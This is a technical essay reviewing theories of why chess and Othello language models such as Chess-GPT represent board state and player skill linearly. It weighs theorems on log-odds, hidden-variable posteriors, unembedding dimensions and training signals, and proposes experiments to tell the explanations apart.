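Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, ask why such directions arise. In their model, the context fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The next token then determines the value of every concept. Each combination of values has its own token, so the concepts, in their words, "can always be read off" the token.

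One of their results concerns matched log-odds. Take two tokens that differ only in concept i, and let Δ(c) be the difference between their unembedding vectors, where c stands for the values of all the other concepts. Suppose the network has learned the same log-odds k for concept i in every context that leaves it open, whatever c is. Then

Δ(c) · h = k and Δ(c′) · h = k, so (Δ(c) − Δ(c′)) · h = 0

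for any two settings c and c′ and every such context. The two differences can therefore disagree only along directions in which these context vectors have no component. With those directions projected out, the differences are parallel.

The matched log-odds condition holds when the concepts are independent of one another, but the contents of chess squares are not independent. White has only one king, so a white king on g1 rules out one on e1. Jiang and colleagues consider the condition too strict for language as well, and their main result does not require it.

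That result relies on gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the training loss. Suppose the network has to learn only two contexts, one in which concept i is certainly true and one in which it is certainly false. Every difference Δ(c) then has to separate the same two context vectors, with a large positive product for one and a large negative product for the other. Because a softmax probability never quite reaches zero, training can always reduce the loss by making these products larger in magnitude. Gradient descent on such a loss is known to approach the direction that separates the two context vectors by the widest margin. This direction is the same for every c, so all the differences end up parallel. If the context vectors also change during training, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two context vectors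 comes to point in the same direction too.

The proof covers only this simplified part of next-token training, in the limit of infinitely many steps. Simulations support the result more broadly. With three to seven concepts, the differences between token vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.97 to nearly 1.00, even though the concepts depended on one another in random ways.

Chess-GPT's vocabulary is far too small to fit this model. If every combination of m yes-or-no concepts has its own token, the vocabulary needs 2^m tokens, so 32 characters can distinguish at most five concepts. Two squares of a chessboard, with 13 possible contents each, already have up to 169 combinations. The simulations also had more token vectors than dimensions, with seven concepts requiring 128 vectors in seven dimensions, while Chess-GPT has only 32 vectors in 512 dimensions.

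Jiang and colleagues have a good reply, since they say they assume readable concepts for simplicity. The mechanism requires tokens that are nearly impossible in some contexts and possible in others, and the rules of chess produce many of them. After "N", for example, "f" can follow only if a knight can move to the f-file, or if two knights can reach the same square and one of them is on the f-file. Training should push the contexts where "f" is possible away from those where it is not. This could give the last layer a direction for "f is possible after N", but that fact depends on several pieces at once and is not a weighted sum of their locations. The mechanism would still not explain a separate direction for a knight on f3. Jiang and colleagues expect their ideas to extend beyond language and cite the AlphaZero probes as an example of linearity elsewhere, but they don't work out such a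 case.

### Hidden causes and their probabilities

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that tokens reveal the concepts. They assume that hidden discrete variables c produce both the text so far, x, and the next token, a:

p(x, a) = sum over c of p(c) · p(x | c) · p(a | c)

The variables may depend on one another in any way, and some may shape the text without appearing in it explicitly. One of their examples is a speaker's intent. A chess player's skill fits this description well, so their theory is a stronger candidate to explain the skill direction than the token-pair accounts are.

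Their theorem states that, under certain conditions,

h ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b

The log posterior, log p(c | x), lists the log probability of each possible combination of hidden values given the text. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all texts, so if c included skill and the theorem held, evidence about skill would shift h along fixed directions.

The derivation begins with Bayes' rule. For any hidden state c,

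log p(a | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(a | c) − log p(c | x, a)

The left side does not contain c, so averaging both sides over the hidden states that typically go with token a, with weights p(c | a), leaves it unchanged. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token a₀ turns the left side into log-odds, which softmax makes linear in h:

(u(a) − u(a₀)) · h = sum over c of [p(c | a) − p(c | a₀)] · log p(c | x) + constant − remainder

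The remainder consists of the terms with log p(c | x, a) and log p(c | x, a₀). Each token a gives one such equation. If there are as many independent equations as h has entries, one can solve for h, and the theorem follows if the remainder is negligible.

Four conditions make this work. The diversity condition supplies enough equations. If h has m entries, there must be m + 1 tokens for which the matrix

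[u(a₁) − u(a₀), u(a₂) − u(a₀), …, u(aₘ) − u(a₀)]

is invertible. Next, the text and the next token together must almost determine the hidden state. Liu and colleagues write ε for the probability of all hidden states other than the most likely one,

ε = 1 − max over c of p(c | x, a)

and the approximation holds as ε approaches 0. The total variation condition limits how much a token reveals when one sees it without its context:

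½ · sum over c of |p(c | a) − p(c | a₀)| = o(1 / |log ε|)

The left side runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and the notation o(…) means that it must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. Finally, the coverage condition requires that swapping the next token hardly changes the probabilities of the relevant hidden states:

|log p(c | x, a) − log p(c | x, a₀)| ≤ δ, with δ approaching 0

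The formula for p(x, a) also assumes that the next token does not depend on the text once c is given. This fails if c is skill alone, because two equally strong players make different moves in different positions. For chess, c must also include the board, the castling rights and the part of the current move already written, so the theorem can't be applied to skill alone.

With all this included, the total variation condition fails badly for single characters. A space usually comes after a complete move, and an "N" usually comes at the start of one. The hidden states that occur with a space hardly overlap with those that occur with an "N", so the left side of the condition is close to 1 for this pair, when it should be close to 0.

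Even where the condition holds, it creates another problem. The differences p(c | a) − p(c | a₀) that it requires to be small are also the weights on the log posterior. Unless the entries of log p(c | x) are much larger in magnitude than |log ε|, the term that carries the concepts shrinks along with the remainder. The theorem shows that the remainder becomes small, but not that it becomes small relative to this term. This matters for skill because a single character out of context gives almost no information about the player's strength.

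Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, bring the theory closer to what probes measure. Instead of one entry for each combination of all hidden values, the list has separate entries for each concept:

h ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x); log p(z₂ | x); …] + b

In chess, z₁ could be the contents of square a1, z₂ the contents of b1, and so on. Karvonen's probes, one for each square, estimate probabilities of this kind. The theorem still assumes the diversity condition and a form of the total variation condition. It also requires the entropy H(z | x), the uncertainty about the concepts that remains once the text is known, to be close to zero.

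The formula gives the activations in terms of the concepts, but a probe has to recover the concepts from the activations. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this inverse problem has many solutions, particularly when there are more concepts than dimensions, and also assumes that only a few concepts are active at a time. The board alone gives 768 independent entries, one for each kind of piece on each square, while Chess-GPT's h has 512 dimensions. A probe can still succeed because real positions make up a tiny share of the possible combinations, but its success depends on properties of A that the theorem does not guarantee.

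### Certain boards and uncertain ratings

These theorems are hard to apply to the board and to skill, for opposite reasons. A complete record of the moves determines the board, so the correct board has probability 1 and every other board has probability 0. Because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, the log posterior has an infinite entry for each wrong board, and no finite activation vector can be a weighted sum of such entries. In the derivation, the sum over hidden states and the remainder both become infinite, even though the log-odds of two legal moves are finite.

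The explanation could use the network's own probabilities instead of the true ones, since the network's need not be exactly zero. Suppose one network gives a wrong board a probability of e^(−10) and another gives it e^(−20). Their predictions could be nearly identical, but the log posterior's entry for that board would be −10 in the first network and −20 in the second. The game records don't determine these values, or which of two wrong boards should be more probable. The values would depend on how long training lasted and how strongly it penalised large weights. An explanation of the board's directions would have to account for these training choices, and the theorem doesn't.

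Liu and colleagues can reply that classification needs only the right sign. A corollary of their theorem says that texts differing in one concept become linearly separable as the text comes close to determining the concepts. Chess meets this condition better than ordinary language, in which intent or tone often remains ambiguous. But the corollary assumes the theorem's formula, so it also needs the diversity condition, and it requires that one set of weights can undo the mixing by A for the concept in question.

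The log posterior for skill is finite because the moves never fully determine skill, but this uncertainty conflicts with the conditions on ε and H(z | x). If the game so far gives odds of 12 to 1 that White is strong rather than weak, the probability that White is weak is still 1/13, or about 0.08. The entropy is 0.39 bits, compared with 1 bit when both are equally likely. With many rating levels instead of two, much more uncertainty would remain.

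When skill is uncertain, the next-character probability is an average over players of different strengths. The logarithm of an average is generally not a weighted sum of logarithms, and the difference goes into the remainder. The approximation should improve as a game goes on and evidence about skill accumulates. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, linear classifiers recovered the hidden variables more accurately when the data contained more observed variables. The theory may therefore describe skill fairly well late in a long game, but it doesn't guarantee the exact relation, and its total variation condition still fails for the full hidden state.

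### Thirty-one visible directions

Both theorems by Liu and colleagues require at least one more token than h has entries. For Chess-GPT that means 513 tokens, but it has only 32. With one character as the reference, there are 31 differences between unembedding vectors, and they span at most 31 of the 512 dimensions. Any part of h perpendicular to all of these differences has no effect on any of the log-odds.

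The same counting applies to the other models. Davis and colleagues' chess model has a vocabulary of 72 tokens. The version of Othello-GPT described in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) has 61, including one for a pass.

| Model | Tokens | Dimensions | Visible to the output, at most | Not visible, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT | 32 | 512 | 31 | 481 |
| Davis and colleagues' chess model | 72 | 768 | 71 | 697 |
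| Othello-GPT | 61 | 512 | 60 | 452 |

Even fewer directions matter in practice at the points where the probes read Chess-GPT. After the full stop that follows a move number, White's move can begin with only 14 characters: the letters a to h for a pawn, the five piece letters, and the O of castling. The model only has to give the other 18 very low probabilities, so 13 log-odds describe almost everything it predicts there.

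This shortage comes from writing chess one character at a time. General language models usually have many more tokens than dimensions; the Llama 2 model that Park and colleagues studied has about 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. A chess model with one token for every possible pair of starting and ending squares would have nearly 2,000 tokens, enough for 512 dimensions. If the diversity condition were the reason models represent the board linearly, the board representation in this model's last layer should be clearly more linear than in Chess-GPT's.

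In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) worked out which properties two networks must share if they give the same probabilities for every text but the diversity condition fails. Let F be the space that the vectors h span over all texts, and G the space that the differences u(a) − u(a₀) span. The log-odds depend only on the parts of h and of these differences that lie in two smaller spaces, the projections of F and G onto each other. The dimension of these spaces is the model's effective complexity, which is at most 31 for Chess-GPT.

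They proved that two networks give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects their visible parts. A linear property of the visible parts therefore holds in all such networks or in none. Everything else in h "can be arbitrarily distorted". Scrambling the other 481 dimensions of the vector that Chess-GPT feeds to its unembedding, in any non-linear way, would leave its predictions exactly the same, but a linear probe for the board might then fail. If the probe relies on those dimensions, no theorem about the output probabilities can explain why it works.

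*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For a linear probe, two networks are equivalent if an invertible linear map connects their full activation vectors. If we compare only outputs, many more networks are equivalent, including some that do not represent the board linearly.

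Marconato and colleagues' version of linear probing also fits the board better than skill. They add a question to the text, such as "Is the text written in English?", and test whether a weighted sum of the activations before the question predicts the answer. Chess notation can express some questions of this kind, and Toshniwal and colleagues in effect asked one when they added "f1" to a game and checked where their model would move the piece. But no string of chess moves can express a question about White's rating. Even for questions that the notation can express, the theorem shows only that equivalent networks agree on whether a weighted sum predicts the answer, not that one does.

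Marconato and colleagues themselves offer the best reply. According to their theorem, equal predictions do not guarantee parallel directions, but plots of real language models often show them. The researchers suggest that the choice of dimension, the training algorithm or the architecture favours models without large distortions in the invisible part. This is plausible for Chess-GPT. Its layers add to the residual stream, so a board written there by a middle layer remains until a later layer overwrites it. Only the prediction step uses the last layer's output, so there is little training pressure to remove a board from the invisible dimensions. This would explain why a linear board remains at the last layer, but not why it was linear in the first place.

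Balogh and Jelasity provide evidence that a chess model can represent the board linearly in directions that its output makes little use of. They list 71 tokens for their 768-dimensional models, so at most 70 independent directions can affect the next-token probabilities. The gradient of the next-token loss lies in the span of these directions because it is a weighted sum of unembedding vectors whose weights add up to zero. They trained a Lichess model jointly with a board probe, which read the board almost perfectly. The average cosine similarity between the probe's gradient and the next-token gradient was only 0.010, lower than without joint training.

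They conclude from such figures that the board and the next-token prediction use "independent subspaces", but the cosines alone can't establish this. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, so gradients would be nearly perpendicular by default. Even within the same 70-dimensional space, two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.12 in size, and because its sign varies, an average over many positions could still be close to zero. Park and colleagues also showed that stretching and skewing a model's activation space, with a matching change to the unembedding, can leave every probability unchanged. Such a change alters cosines, so the training objective alone doesn't give them a fixed meaning. It would be more informative to measure what share of the squared length of the probe's weights lies in the 70 visible directions,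 which would be about 9% for an unrelated direction.

### The last layer and the middle layers

All of these theorems concern the vector that the unembedding multiplies. Chess-GPT's board is easiest to read in earlier layers, where the log-odds are not a linear function of the activations because more attention heads and MLPs follow. The limit of 31 directions does not apply there either, because later layers can turn a change in any of the 512 dimensions into a change in the directions that affect the log-odds. This fits Karvonen's board edits, which worked in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last one.

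Probe accuracy does not always decline towards the output. In Othello-GPT, *From States to Dynamics* reports a probe accuracy of 99.4% to 99.5% in each of the last three layers, so the final representation contains a nearly complete linear board. But each square has three possible states, which take two independent readings to distinguish, so the whole board requires about 128 readings. Only 60 directions can affect the output. If the probe's directions are linearly independent, many of them must lie partly outside the space spanned by those 60. The theorems can account for only part of the board, even when it is represented in the layer to which they apply.

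Skill fits the assumption about layers, because Karvonen's skill probes were most accurate at the end of both models. A single skill direction could also easily fit among the 31. The log-odds account can therefore be tested for skill by training one probe on only the 31 log-odds that Chess-GPT outputs at each full stop, and another on the 481 dimensions that cannot affect them. Karvonen reports neither result. If the 31 log-odds alone gave an accuracy close to the original 90%, training on the next character could explain most of what the probe detects. If the other dimensions did much better, most of the skill information would lie where these theorems don't constrain its form.

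## How the board and skill reach the next-character probabilities

The board and the players' skill both affect which character Chess-GPT should write next, but neither always favours one character over another, so a fixed contrast between two tokens can't represent either. They have to influence the output through layers that combine them with the rest of the position. The way those layers read the residual stream suggests another explanation for why the model represents the board and skill linearly.

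### One knight and one rook

After 1.e4 e5, the text ends with "2." and White is to move. The knight on g1 can go to f3, e2 or h3, and the knight on b1 can go to c3 or a3. Most players continue 2.Nf3, so a good model gives "N" a high probability and, once "N" is in the text, gives "f" a high probability too.

Without the knight on g1, "N" would be less likely, because the most popular move, Nf3, would be impossible. After "N", "f" would be illegal, since the other knight can reach only a3 and c3, so the log-odds of "f" over "c" would fall from positive to strongly negative.

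The same knight makes different characters more likely in other positions. After 1.e4 e5 2.f3 Nc6, a white pawn stands on f3, so "f" after "N" is illegal with or without the knight on g1. A knight on g1 makes "e" and "h" legal. The relevant character also changes within a single move. The knight raises the probability of "N" right after the full stop, but a second "N" straight after the first would be an error. The model has to combine the knight's location with the other pieces and the part of the move already written, and only the result determines which characters should be more likely than others.

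Black's rook on a8 is a harder case. At the same full stop, White can't capture it or come near it, and removing it wouldn't change White's legal moves and would barely change their probabilities. The rook matters much later, if Black castles on the king's side and clears the back row so that the rooks on a8 and f8 can both reach d8. The move must then be written "Rad8" or "Rfd8" to show which rook moves, whereas without the a8 rook it would be "Rd8", so the a8 rook now affects which character follows "R".

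At move 2, a model doesn't need to represent the opponent's rooks to predict the next character. Yet Karvonen's probes read the opponent's rooks almost as well as the player's own. The probes' scores are averages over many positions. In some of these, the opponent's rooks limit the next move, so the scores don't show how well the probes read pieces that don't yet matter.

### Training signals from later characters

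*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why training can still reward the model for representing such a piece. It splits the training signal that shapes the activations at one point in the text into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from predicting later tokens, because attention heads at later points read the activations at this one. The shared part exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every point in the text, so if tracking Black's rooks helps on Black's turns, the weights that track them also run on White's turns.

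Rofin and colleagues measured these parts in a 6-layer Othello model. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves. They trained the model, fitted linear probes to it, and then retrained it from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. At each step of the retraining, they calculated how far each part of the update moved the probes' readings towards their final values. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals. A positive total means that the signal helped build the representation.

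| Training signal | Useful squares | Other occupied squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Squares that don't affect the next move get no measurable direct training signal. The model still learns them, mostly through shared weights, but less well. At every layer, probes were more accurate on squares that do affect the next move, and the gap widened with depth.

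The figures come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. If Chess-GPT works similarly, that would explain the rook on a8, because the rook is useful on Black's turns and the model uses the same weights throughout the game. The slightly lower probe scores for the opponent's pieces would also be consistent with this explanation. But the method takes the probe's direction as given and traces how the model came to use it, so it explains why the model represents the information but not why the representation is linear.

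### Mixing strong and weak players

Skill is relevant to nearly every move, but its effect on the output depends on the position. Let π be the probability, given the game so far, that the player to move is strong. The best prediction for a character a is then a mixture:

p(a) = π · p(a | strong) + (1 − π) · p(a | weak)

Suppose that in some position strong players begin their move with "N" 60% of the time and "Q" 20% of the time, while weak players begin with "N" 30% of the time and "Q" 40% of the time. The log-odds of "N" over "Q" are log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29 if the player is certainly weak, log(0.45/0.30) = 0.41 if the player is equally likely to be weak or strong (π = 0.5), and log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 if the player is certainly strong.

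| Log-odds of strong over weak | π | Log-odds of "N" over "Q" |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −0.26 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.07 |

Additional evidence of skill has less effect when the log-odds of skill are already high. Raising them from 0 to 2 adds 0.52 to the right-hand column, raising them from 2 to 4 adds only 0.15, and no further evidence can push the value above 1.10. The output's log-odds are linear in the last activation vector h, so a layer before the unembedding has to make the effect level off. If the network only stored the log-odds of skill along one direction of h, the unembedding would apply a fixed weight to them, and each increase of 2 would add the same amount.

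Storing π itself would almost work in this example, but only because the numbers happen to keep the log-odds of "N" over "Q" within about 0.01 of a straight line in π. If the queen moves lost at once and strong players made them only 0.1% of the time, the log-odds would rise by 1.1 as π went from 0 to 0.5 and by 5.6 as it went from 0.5 to 1. No single scale for skill makes the log-odds of every pair of characters linear.

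The effect of skill can also have the opposite sign from the previous position, making knight moves less likely as skill increases. For example, if White's queen is under attack and weak players often overlook the threat, strong players might choose "Q" 60% of the time and "N" 20%, while weak players choose "Q" 30% and "N" 40%. As π rises from 0 to 1, the log-odds of "N" over "Q" then fall from 0.29 to −1.10.

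### A vector added after the last layer

This limits what a skill vector can do at the very end of the network. If Karvonen's vector v entered only after the last layer, and we set normalisation aside, the logit of character a would become

z′(a) = u(a) · (h + αv) = z(a) + α · u(a) · v

The added term is the same in every position, so it favours "N" over "Q" in both of the positions above or in neither. It therefore moves the prediction closer to strong play in one position and further from it in the other.

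Normalisation changes this only a little. Let s be the factor by which the model divides the residual stream before the edit, and s′ the factor after it. Then

z′(a) = (s / s′) · z(a) + (α / s′) · u(a) · v

The ratio s/s′ multiplies all the original logits, which makes the probabilities more or less concentrated without changing the characters' ranking. The other term now varies in size between positions, but it always raises the same characters' logits relative to the rest.

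A fixed preference can still be useful. A version of Maia-2 in which the rating could probably do little more than shift each move's logit by a set amount predicted human moves almost as well as the full network. But Maia-2 chooses among whole moves, so it can learn to discourage a particular early queen move. A fixed shift in Chess-GPT acts on single characters, so raising "f" encourages pawn moves on the f-file as much as knight moves to f3. A vector that makes the model choose better moves in many positions must therefore interact with the board in a layer before the end of the network.

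Even through a single neuron, adding the same constant vector in every position can have an effect that depends on the position. Let b be 1 if a certain knight move would stop a threat and 0 otherwise, let s be the skill reading, and let the neuron's output be max(0, b + s − 1). At s = 0 the neuron is inactive in every position. If the edit raises s to 1, the neuron becomes active only where b is 1, so it can raise the logit of "N" only in those positions. Attention can also produce such an effect, as in Maia-2, where the rating changes the attention queries.

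The layers at which steering worked are consistent with the skill vector acting mainly through later layers. In Karvonen's best edits for raising skill, the earliest layer edited was always followed by two to four more. However, all these edits also included the last layer, and Karvonen reports single-layer results only for the board, where an edit at the last layer barely improved on the baseline. Adding the skill vector at the last layer alone would test the argument directly, since it should bring little or no gain.

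### Reading through weighted sums

If neither the board nor player skill is a fixed contrast at the output, the unembedding is unlikely to be the reason both are represented linearly in the middle layers. The main rival explanation is that later layers can use linear representations more easily. An attention head multiplies the normalised residual stream by matrices to get its queries, keys and values, and each MLP neuron starts from a weighted sum. Both can read information stored along a direction immediately, whereas information stored in a more tangled form needs extra computation first. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, argues that matrix multiplication handles linear features most readily, while more complex encodings would take several layers to decode.

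Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) state this view most clearly in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, writing that "architecture constrains what form" representations "must take". Their theorem concerns linear interfaces, meaning the unembedding and the part of an attention head that copies information from one point in the text to another. If such an interface reads a feature from the activation vector h with weights w, its output is w · h. The activation vectors of two contexts that need the same output can then differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so whatever the interface reads of the feature lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

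The proof is short because Saurez and colleagues consider only features that a linear interface can decode, and conclude that such features are linear. To apply the theorem to the rook on a8, one would first have to show that some attention head reads the rook in this way. The theorem also leaves out MLPs, which can combine several weighted sums non-linearly. For instance, two neurons could recover the colour of an Othello disc from "mine" or "yours" and the player to move, although no single weighted sum can. Later layers can easily read a feature stored along a straight direction, but they do not require features to be stored that way.

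*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) reports that the number of features a layer can store and make linearly accessible grows exponentially with its number of neurons. Chess-GPT's 512 dimensions may therefore be enough for the whole board. The same paper points out that the next layer, with d neurons, amounts to only d linear probes. That layer must therefore do more than extract features one at a time.

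Unlike the output's log-odds, this explanation covers the middle layers, where the board is most readable, and information that the model keeps for later characters, because attention heads at later points also read through matrices. It also applies to AlphaZero, whose convolutions are weighted sums too. Yet *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* calls the idea that networks tend to represent information in ways that make it easy to retrieve "largely speculative" and lists the greater linearity of middle layers as an open problem. The survey also collects counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Weighted sums can read a circle's two coordinates, so linear reading does not require each concept to lie on a single line.

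### Rule-like neurons in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT provides some direct evidence of how later layers use the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to predict each MLP neuron's activity from the state of the game. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests, such as whether a certain square is empty. Trees with at most four tests in a row explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (counting layers from zero).

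Many of these neurons detect that a move is legal for a particular reason. Typically, the reason is that one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own. A single neuron can check all three conditions by adding three values, each 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, and subtracting 2.5. The result is positive only when all three conditions hold. This is easy if each condition has its own direction, and much harder if the board is encoded nonlinearly.

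To test whether the neurons matter, Singh and colleagues set those that matched a given pattern to zero. Outside the central 4×4 block of the board, this lowered the legal move's probability by an average of 0.062 in positions where that pattern made the square legal, and by 0.031 where a different pattern made the same square legal. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group of positions and 0.8% of the second. The neurons clearly contribute to the probability of moves that their own patterns make legal, but other parts of the network must also contribute much of it, since most of the moves kept a good deal of their probability.

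These results favour the explanation from later layers for the discs and the log-odds explanation for move legality. Othello-GPT has a token for each playable square, so whether h3 is legal is close to a fixed contrast between output logits. Whether the disc on g3 is "mine" is an intermediate feature that the neurons use to compute those logits.

Trees given the probes' readings did about as well as trees given the true board. This is some evidence that the neurons use the probes' directions, which a good fit to the true board alone doesn't prove. It is less clear which came first in training. The neurons may have led earlier layers to form a linear representation, or they may have adapted to one that already existed.

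### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

In a Sudoku puzzle, each digit from 1 to 9 must appear once in every row, every column and every 3×3 box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions, with one token for each way of placing a digit in a cell. It fully solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

Linear probes for the digit in a single cell levelled off at 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. Probes for subtler facts, such as which digits could still go into an empty cell, were also perfect.

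The rules account for this difference. A digit can go into an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so it is enough to check that the three "present" readings add up to zero. The same readings can't determine what a filled cell contains. For example, if there are 5s in row 1, column 5, in row 5, column 1, and in row 2, column 2, then the first row, first column and first box all contain a 5, but the top left cell doesn't. Elimination may partly explain the 80%, since few digits will be present in all three groups.

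Kniazev and Fijalkow also edited the activations at the step before the model placed a digit, so that the readings for that digit's row, column and box matched those after the placement. At layer 4, the edit lowered the placement's logit by about 25 and changed the model's top choice in over 99% of cases. The new choice was legal on the original grid in 73% of cases, so the edit did not simply disrupt the model.

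The Sudoku study fits the idea that networks linearly represent the information that later computation needs. Whether a digit can legally go in a cell depends on the cell's row, column and box, so the model doesn't need a clean linear representation of each cell. Legal chess moves depend on the contents of individual squares, which Chess-GPT does represent linearly.

But the log-odds explanation fits the Sudoku model just as well. A 5 in row 1 rules out the same nine placements in every puzzle, a 5 in each of that row's nine cells. Unlike a knight on g1, this constraint is nearly a fixed contrast between tokens, so one constant vector added at the end could enforce it correctly in every puzzle. The unembedding has a matching structure. Its rows for placements with the same digit and grid row have a cosine similarity of 0.2, those for placements that also share a box have 0.37, and those for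 unrelated placements are nearly perpendicular. The model also has 729 placement tokens for 576 dimensions, so it doesn't have Chess-GPT's shortage of tokens. The study shows that a model's linear features need not match the cells a person sees, but its results are consistent with both explanations.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Chess-GPT's output can respond to at most 31 of the 512 dimensions of h. The most direct test would split the probe's vector for a pawn into a part inside those dimensions and a part outside them, then subtract each part alone in a middle layer. If subtracting the outside part still made the model play as if the pawn were gone, later layers would have to be using that part. No one appears to have published this test for a chess model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) addresses the more general question of how much of the information in a model's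 hidden states survives the projection into its logits.

Another option is to change the network's output layer. Saurez and colleagues trained a 2-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the unembedding. This non-linear output was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20% accuracy in some runs. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded.

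They present the result as evidence that a linear output, and not training dynamics alone, makes representations linear. This evidence is less decisive than it looks. Jiang and colleagues' theorem assumes a linear unembedding, so the experiment falls outside its scope. The probe's target was also the answer itself, not a hidden variable like the position of a rook, and an accurate linear output would make the answer linearly readable by definition. The result also raises a problem for the rival explanation, because an MLP at the output reads through weighted sums just as an MLP in a later layer does, yet the output MLP could evidently use activations that a linear probe couldn't decode.

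Replacing the unembedding with an MLP would be more informative in Chess-GPT. If the middle layers still represented the board linearly, the form of the output could not be the reason for that linearity. If skill was also no longer linear in the last layer, the form of the output would explain the result for skill, and the other explanation would be right about the board. Replacing the softmax and its loss with, for example, a separate yes-or-no prediction for each character would test the role of the loss. No such chess model seems to exist.

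*Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed the Pythia language models through training and found that a linear probe could detect whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's own output used the difference. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the gap was clear at step 512. This timing also counts against the idea that the output creates the direction. But the form of an English noun usually shows whether it is singular or plural, so even a barely trained network may pass that information on. The board would be a better test, because the text doesn't state it. If probes could read the pieces before Chess-GPT had learned to make legal moves, the output would be an unlikely cause of the board's directions.

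One could train Chess-GPT "myopically", blocking every training signal from later predictions to earlier activations, to separate a piece's use in the current prediction from its use in later ones. Rofin and colleagues found that models trained this way failed a toy task that required two attention layers to cooperate. On children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech worked about as well as they did with ordinary training. In chess, it should reduce probe accuracy on White's turns more for Black's a8 rook than for White's g1 knight, unless shared weights alone are enough to preserve the information about the rook.

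Another test takes less compute and needs only the trained model. Rofin and colleagues remove a feature at one point in the text and measure how the model's predictions change. They then divide the total change for tokens after the next one by the change for the next token. This ratio should be large for the rook on a8 at move 2 and much smaller for the knight on g1, though not zero, because a knight that stays on g1 can still move later.
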